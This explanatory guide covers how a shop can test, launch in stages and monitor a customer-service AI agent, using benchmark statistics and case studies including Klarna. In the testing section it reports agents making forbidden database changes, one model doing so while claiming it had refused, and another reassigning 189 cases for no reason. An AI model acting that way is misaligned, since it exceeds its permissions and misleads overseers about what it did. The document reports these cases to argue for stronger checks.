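Even a simulator that picks the better agent may be wrong about how much better it is. *UserArena* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with a live test of two shopping policies. Two general-purpose models overstated the difference between the policies by factors of about 1.6 and 2.2, and the most accurate method understated it by 28.7%. With errors of that size, if a simulation predicts that a new agent will solve 10 more problems per 100 conversations, the real gain could be from about 5 to 14.

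## Testing, launching and monitoring an agent in a shop

After choosing a model, a shop still has to test how its agent handles the shop's own customers, rules and software. It can start with tests that cannot harm anyone, then give the agent permissions one at a time if the results are good enough. The examples below use a hypothetical shop with 10,000 conversations a day.

### List the shop's contact reasons

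The shop first needs to know why customers write. Representatives often pick ticket labels in a hurry, so it is better to have someone read several hundred randomly chosen conversations and sort them by reason. The shop can then look for the closest public benchmark for each one:

| Contact reason | Share of conversations | Closest public test | What the shop still has to test |
|---|---|---|---|
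| Delivery questions | 35% | Mix-ECom logistics | Its own carriers' records |
| Returns and exchanges | 20% | τ³-bench retail | Its own return rules |
| Questions before a purchase | 15% | Mix-ECom pre-purchase | Its own products |
| Order changes | 10% | τ³-bench retail | Its own order software |
| Damaged or missing goods | 10% | ECom-Bench, Mix-ECom, DRIP-R | Photos of its own products |
| Loyalty points and subscriptions | 6% | No close match | Everything |
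| Product safety and other | 4% | No close match | Everything |

A good benchmark score gives no evidence of how an agent will handle the conversations in the last two rows, which total 1,000 a day. Even a benchmark that closely matches a row only tests the same kind of task under another shop's rules. The sample should also include a busy season, since summer tickets alone would miss the returns that follow the holidays.

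### Build tests from past tickets

Two experienced employees should separately work out the right outcome for each old ticket from the current policy, as when checking a benchmark's answer key. The original reply is unreliable because the representative may have made a mistake or an exception, or the policy may have changed since. If the employees disagree, the shop has to clarify the rule or accept both outcomes.

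For each test, the shop should write down which records may change, which facts the customer needs, which promises the policy forbids, and whether the agent should hand the case to a person. If a language model plays the customer, the shop should first check that it behaves like real customers.

The shop should draw some tests from a random sample of tickets and others from requests where a mistake would be expensive. It should keep the two sets separate, because only the random set can show how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

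The agent should work on a copy of the shop's database, which the shop restores before every test run. A program should then compare the whole database with the expected one, because checking only the order in question can miss damage elsewhere. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models on 20 tasks from simulated business service desks. In one task, the agent was not allowed to make a change because a board had not yet approved it. Three of the models caused damage in 20 runs of that task, and the benchmark's checks passed 18 of those runs because they covered only the fields that the task was about.

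Reading the conversation would not have been a reliable substitute, because Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while reporting that it had refused.

### Run each test several times

Khurdi repeated the tasks 8 to 32 times per model. No model caused damage in every run of any task, so a single run could easily miss the problem. Among the 13 model-task combinations that produced damage while the tests were being developed, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% for three models that Khurdi had kept aside to confirm the result, but it is based on only five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set in advance.

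Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate of about 16%, a tester would need 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%:

| Runs of the task | Chance that all of them look clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 8 | 26% |
| 18 | 5% |

Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be fairly common but not certain, so these rates don't carry over to a shop's ordinary requests. The same arithmetic still applies, and the rarer the damage, the more runs a shop needs to detect it. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong card in 2% of runs, the shop needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

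Few shops can run every test 149 times. A reasonable compromise is to run delivery questions three times and tests that involve refunds, cancellations or changes of address at least 20 times. The shop should block an action in code if even 20 runs would probably miss a dangerous error.

### Set separate limits for each kind of harm

An average success rate can favour the more dangerous agent. Suppose a shop tests two agents in 1,000 conversations each:

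| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 920 | 940 |
| Harmful write action | 1 | 12 |
| Fabrication | 8 | 10 |
| Missed escalation | 6 | 18 |
| Unnecessary escalation or unfinished work | 65 | 20 |

Agent B has the better average, but at 10,000 conversations a day it would make about 120 harmful changes, compared with about 10 for Agent A. Most of Agent A's failures only take up staff time.

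The shop should therefore set a limit for each kind of harm before it sees the results, and reject any agent that exceeds one. The limit for missed escalations should be a percentage of the conversations that needed a person. If there were 60 of these, Agent B missed 30%.

A shop can set its limit for harmful write actions by estimating how many its staff could find and repair. If 500 conversations a day involve a refund and the staff can find and correct five bad refunds a day, the limit is 1% of refund conversations. For errors that nobody can repair, such as showing one customer another's address, the shop should accept no cases in testing.

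A combined safety score can hide how serious an agent's violations are. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard scores accuracy, consistency, robustness and safety separately, which is more useful than one average. However, its leading agent gets 0.99 for safety but only 0.50 on the harm component of that score. The published numbers are consistent with a formula that multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are, so a few serious violations barely lower the score.

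Consistency also needs to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is perfectly consistent. On the same leaderboard, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has more consistent outcomes than one with 78.5%.

The results should also include the number of records affected. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent reassigned 189 cases it had no reason to change. The run still counted as low severity because the scoring was based only on the type of change.

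### What 300 clean conversations prove

If an agent causes harm in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 conversations without a harmful action, the limit is 0.99%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 harmful conversations a day. Stricter limits need much larger tests:

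| Highest rate the test should allow | Conversations needed, all without harm | Possible cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

When no conversation causes harm, a common shortcut called the rule of three estimates the upper limit on the harm rate by dividing 3 by the number of conversations. It works well for 300 conversations but overestimates the limit for a handful. For five, it gives 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%.

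One harmful action in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the shop fixes the cause, it needs new conversations for the next test, because it has adjusted the agent to the old ones.

The formula also assumes that the 300 conversations are a random sample of the shop's own, not 10 tickets run 30 times each.

Even a random sample may contain few of the conversations that matter. If 5% of conversations involve a refund, a random 300 would include about 15 of them. Even if the agent handled all 15 correctly, its failure rate on refunds could still be up to 18%, or 90 bad refunds a day. Testing 300 refund conversations instead, with no failures, would lower that upper limit to 1%, or five a day. A shop with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on testing conversations with write actions, and calculate a separate upper limit for their failure rate.

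### Launch in stages

No affordable test will show that serious errors are rarer than one in 10,000, so the first months with real customers are also a test. The shop can limit the damage by starting with few permissions:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the shop checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Suggest replies that a human representative sends or rejects | Accuracy of a random sample of drafts, including rejected ones |
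| Read-only answers | Look up records and answer customers | Fabrications and missed escalations |
| Small reversible writes | Register returns, add order notes, send refunds under $20 after an hour's delay | Wrong changes, and how many the shop managed to undo |
| Larger writes | Cancel orders and send larger refunds | The same, with a review of every serious error |

At each stage, the agent should start with a small, random share of customers and one or two contact reasons. The other customers serve as a comparison group.

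#### Drafts for staff

The best evidence on drafts comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 human representatives, all in their first year, who handled returns, refunds and other after-sales problems. In January and February 2024, about half of them, chosen at random, received AI suggestions about what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

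Representatives with access to the suggestions identified the problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% sooner. Their ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. But after 38% of chats, the customer came back with the same problem within three days, and the suggestions made no detectable difference to that rate. Ni and colleagues note that the company's rules on what representatives could offer stayed the same. Better drafts can therefore make a refusal quicker and politer without solving the customer's problem.

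Reviewers have to grade the AI's drafts directly, because a draft that staff sent may still be wrong. On Taobao, staff sent drafts unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. The lowest-rated fifth of staff used a draft in 40.4% of chats where its diagnosis matched the problem they later recorded, and in 37.0% where it didn't.

Drafts may also hinder good staff. Ratings fell by 0.28 points for the top fifth of representatives and rose by 0.81 for the bottom fifth. The top group spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply, which may explain the fall.

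The size of these effects is less certain, because people who have an unusually bad month tend to do better in the next one anyway. Ratings in the bottom fifth rose by 0.80 among those with access, almost exactly the estimated effect. This would mean that similar representatives without access hardly improved, which is a little surprising. It still seems sensible to let experienced representatives turn the drafts off.

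Company figures for this stage usually measure only speed. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes advisers who used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now type a request. The time saving is plausible, but handling time would fall just as much if some of the codes went to the wrong customers, so a shop also needs to measure accuracy.

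#### Read-only answers

Agents that answer questions before a purchase can increase sales in some shops. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments at a large cross-border retail platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase produced the largest gain, increasing sales by 16.3%. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, which is some evidence that the chatbot did not mislead people into buying.

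However, the comparison group had no live help before buying. A shop whose representatives already answer these questions should expect a smaller gain, or none. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third was its employee.

Without a random comparison group, the same kind of agent can look far more effective. *Williams-Sonoma AI assistants drive customer engagement — and conversions* (Doerer, 2026) reports that shoppers who use Olive, the home-goods retailer's assistant, buy at three times the rate of those who don't. People who ask detailed questions about a sofa are probably already closer to buying one, so the figure doesn't show how many sales Olive caused.

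A small launch can reveal some changes but not others. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a company gave a new version of its assistant to 1,346 users and compared them with 1,328 who kept the old one. The share of replies that offered a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while actual transfers stayed about the same. The share of users who solved their problem themselves appeared to rise by 5.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise. The gain was smaller when the company tested the assistant on more users.

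#### Permission to act

Once the agent can finish cases without staff, the shop should randomly assign each customer to the agent or to the existing service. Assigning by customer rather than by conversation keeps someone who writes twice in the same group.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a careful test comparing two groups of customers. Both groups wrote in during the same seasons and sales campaigns, and the same staff handled the escalations from both. If a better team had handled the agent's escalations, the agent would have got credit for that team's work. The researchers also checked that the groups had been alike before the test began.

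*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) gives results from a similar test of a support agent against an older scripted bot. Over eight days, each handled more than 17,000 conversations:

| Measure | Scripted bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who came back within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
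| Conversations in which the customer asked for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |

The automation rate is presumably close to what other vendors call containment. It could have risen because more customers gave up, but the fall in repeat contacts makes that less likely. Operators also spent about 30% less time per user. These results are good evidence that an agent can take over work from staff without causing more repeat contacts, although the test did not compare the agent with human service.

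None of these experiments measured harmful write actions separately. The argument for starting with small, reversible write actions is therefore based on the damage mistakes can do, not on trial results.

### What to monitor

Each measure misses some failures, so a shop needs several:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts about the same problem | Conversations that ended without solving it | Customers who gave up |
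| Reversed or corrected refunds | Wrong write actions that someone noticed | Overpayments that nobody reported |
| Complaints per 1,000 conversations, by contact reason | Failures that upset customers | Customers who stay silent |
| Audits of random conversations | Fabrications and unnoticed errors | Very rare errors |
| Results by customer group | Failures concentrated in one group | Differences in groups too small to measure |

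An agent's advantage on repeat contacts can depend on how long the shop counts them. In the test above, it was 5.2 points after 48 hours but only 2.9 after five days, so some customers had just taken longer to come back. A shop whose parcels take a week should also count contacts after two weeks, since customers won't report a missing refund until they expect it to have arrived.

Counting quick repeat contacts separately from later ones helps show why customers come back. Among Taobao's top representatives, the extra repeat contacts came mostly within ten minutes, which suggests that the chats had ended too early. A customer who contacts the shop again after a week is more likely to have found that the agent didn't do what it said.

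These comparisons need a lot of customers. If 25% normally come back, each group needs about 7,500 customers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 27%, or about 1,250 for a rise to 30%. A small shop may have to wait weeks for a result and should rely more on audits in the meantime.

Code can check every write action against the policy, so human auditors should focus on what code can't judge, such as whether an explanation was true. They should see the database and the log as well as the conversation. If the agent makes something up in 1% of conversations, an audit of 100 random conversations has a 63% chance of including at least one case.

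A shop rarely knows a customer's dialect or age and should not try to guess. It can still compare results across languages, between new and returning customers, and between phone and computer users. It could also ask customers in a survey whether the agent understood them and let them optionally add details about themselves.

### Withdrawing permissions and repairing harm

The shop should decide before launch when it would take a permission away from the agent, because the decision will be easy to put off once the agent is running. Some errors, such as sending a refund to a stranger's card, should suspend the permission at once. For less serious errors, the rule has to allow for random variation in how often they occur.

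Suppose a shop accepts errors in 1% of small refunds and audits 200 of these refunds each week. It would expect two errors, and it suspends automatic refunds if it finds six or more. An agent whose error rate stays at 1% would trigger a suspension by chance in about one week in 60. If the error rate rises to 4%, the chance of a suspension in any one week is 81%.

When a shop suspends one of the agent's permissions, the agent usually returns to the previous stage. It could still prepare each refund for a human representative to approve. Approving 500 refunds a day takes time, so the shop needs enough staff to do it. An employee on every shift must also have the authority to suspend the permission. After a change of model, policy or tools, the shop should repeat the tests and then run a new trial with a small share of customers.

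Customers harmed by an agent still need help after the shop stops it. Suppose a new policy text on Monday leads the agent to withhold postage refunds for faulty goods, and an auditor notices on Thursday. The shop can search its log for all returns of faulty goods since Monday and refund the postage it owes without waiting for customers to complain. The log must record which versions of the model and policy the agent was using, so that the shop knows where to start its search.

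The shop should normally let the customer keep a small overpayment, since recovering $12 would cost more than $12 in time and goodwill. If the agent gave false information, the shop should contact everyone who received it and honour the promise or compensate those who relied on it. The shop then adds the case to its tests.

### Klarna's claims and its accounts

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, made the best-known claims about AI in customer service. It answers shoppers' questions about payments and refunds, though it isn't a shop itself. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* carries Klarna's announcement from early 2024, when the assistant had been running for a month.

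Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, or two thirds of its customer-service chats. It also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees, matched human representatives on customer satisfaction, reduced repeat inquiries by 25%, and cut the time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to less than two.

The number of conversations is a simple count, and there is little reason to doubt it. The comparisons with human representatives are much less reliable, because the assistant probably handled the easy questions and passed the hard ones to people. Supporting the 25% figure would require a random comparison group, and the announcement does not describe one.

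The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested Klarna's assistant and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He called it "a filter to get to customer support" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*), but he also praised it for not making things up.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had cut service costs too far. He blamed "lower quality" on too much attention to cost and wanted customers always to have the option of a real person, Bloomberg reported in *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025).

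The important change was Klarna's promise that customers could reach a person. According to Ivanova, the new scheme had only two freelance representatives at the time, and a spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Many headlines overstated the change by presenting it as the end of Klarna's experiment.

By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna claimed that its AI assistant did the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive noted that Klarna's customer service and operations costs had nevertheless risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. The number of active customers grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. The savings could therefore be real, but these figures can't confirm them because nobody knows what Klarna would have spent without the assistant.

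The company's filing for its stock-market listing gives a longer series, which Fintech Takes quotes:

| Year | Customer service and operations costs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | −$47 million |
| 2024 | $203 million | −$37 million |

The assistant launched in February 2024, after the larger fall in costs. Something else was reducing costs in 2023, and it may have continued to do so in 2024.

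The same problem affects Klarna's claim that service costs per transaction fell by 40%, from $0.32 to $0.19. Customer Experience Dive reports that this compares early 2025 with early 2023, about a year before the launch. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna goes back even further, to late 2022, and credits AI-enabled productivity for a period in which revenue grew by 104% and the number of employees fell by 49%. Those figures cover the whole company, so a shop can't use them to estimate what a service agent would save.

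Klarna also said that customer satisfaction had not dropped. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and poor handling of complicated questions. Both could be true if most questions were simple, because much worse service for a small share of customers would barely change the average satisfaction score. Satisfaction scores broken down by reason for contact would have shown whether that happened.

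Klarna is starting its next assistant with fewer users. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* reports that a limited number got access on November 17, 2026, to a tool for shopping, bookings and returns. If Klarna compares these users with a random group of customers who don't have the tool, it could publish a far better estimate of the assistant's effect than it had in 2024.
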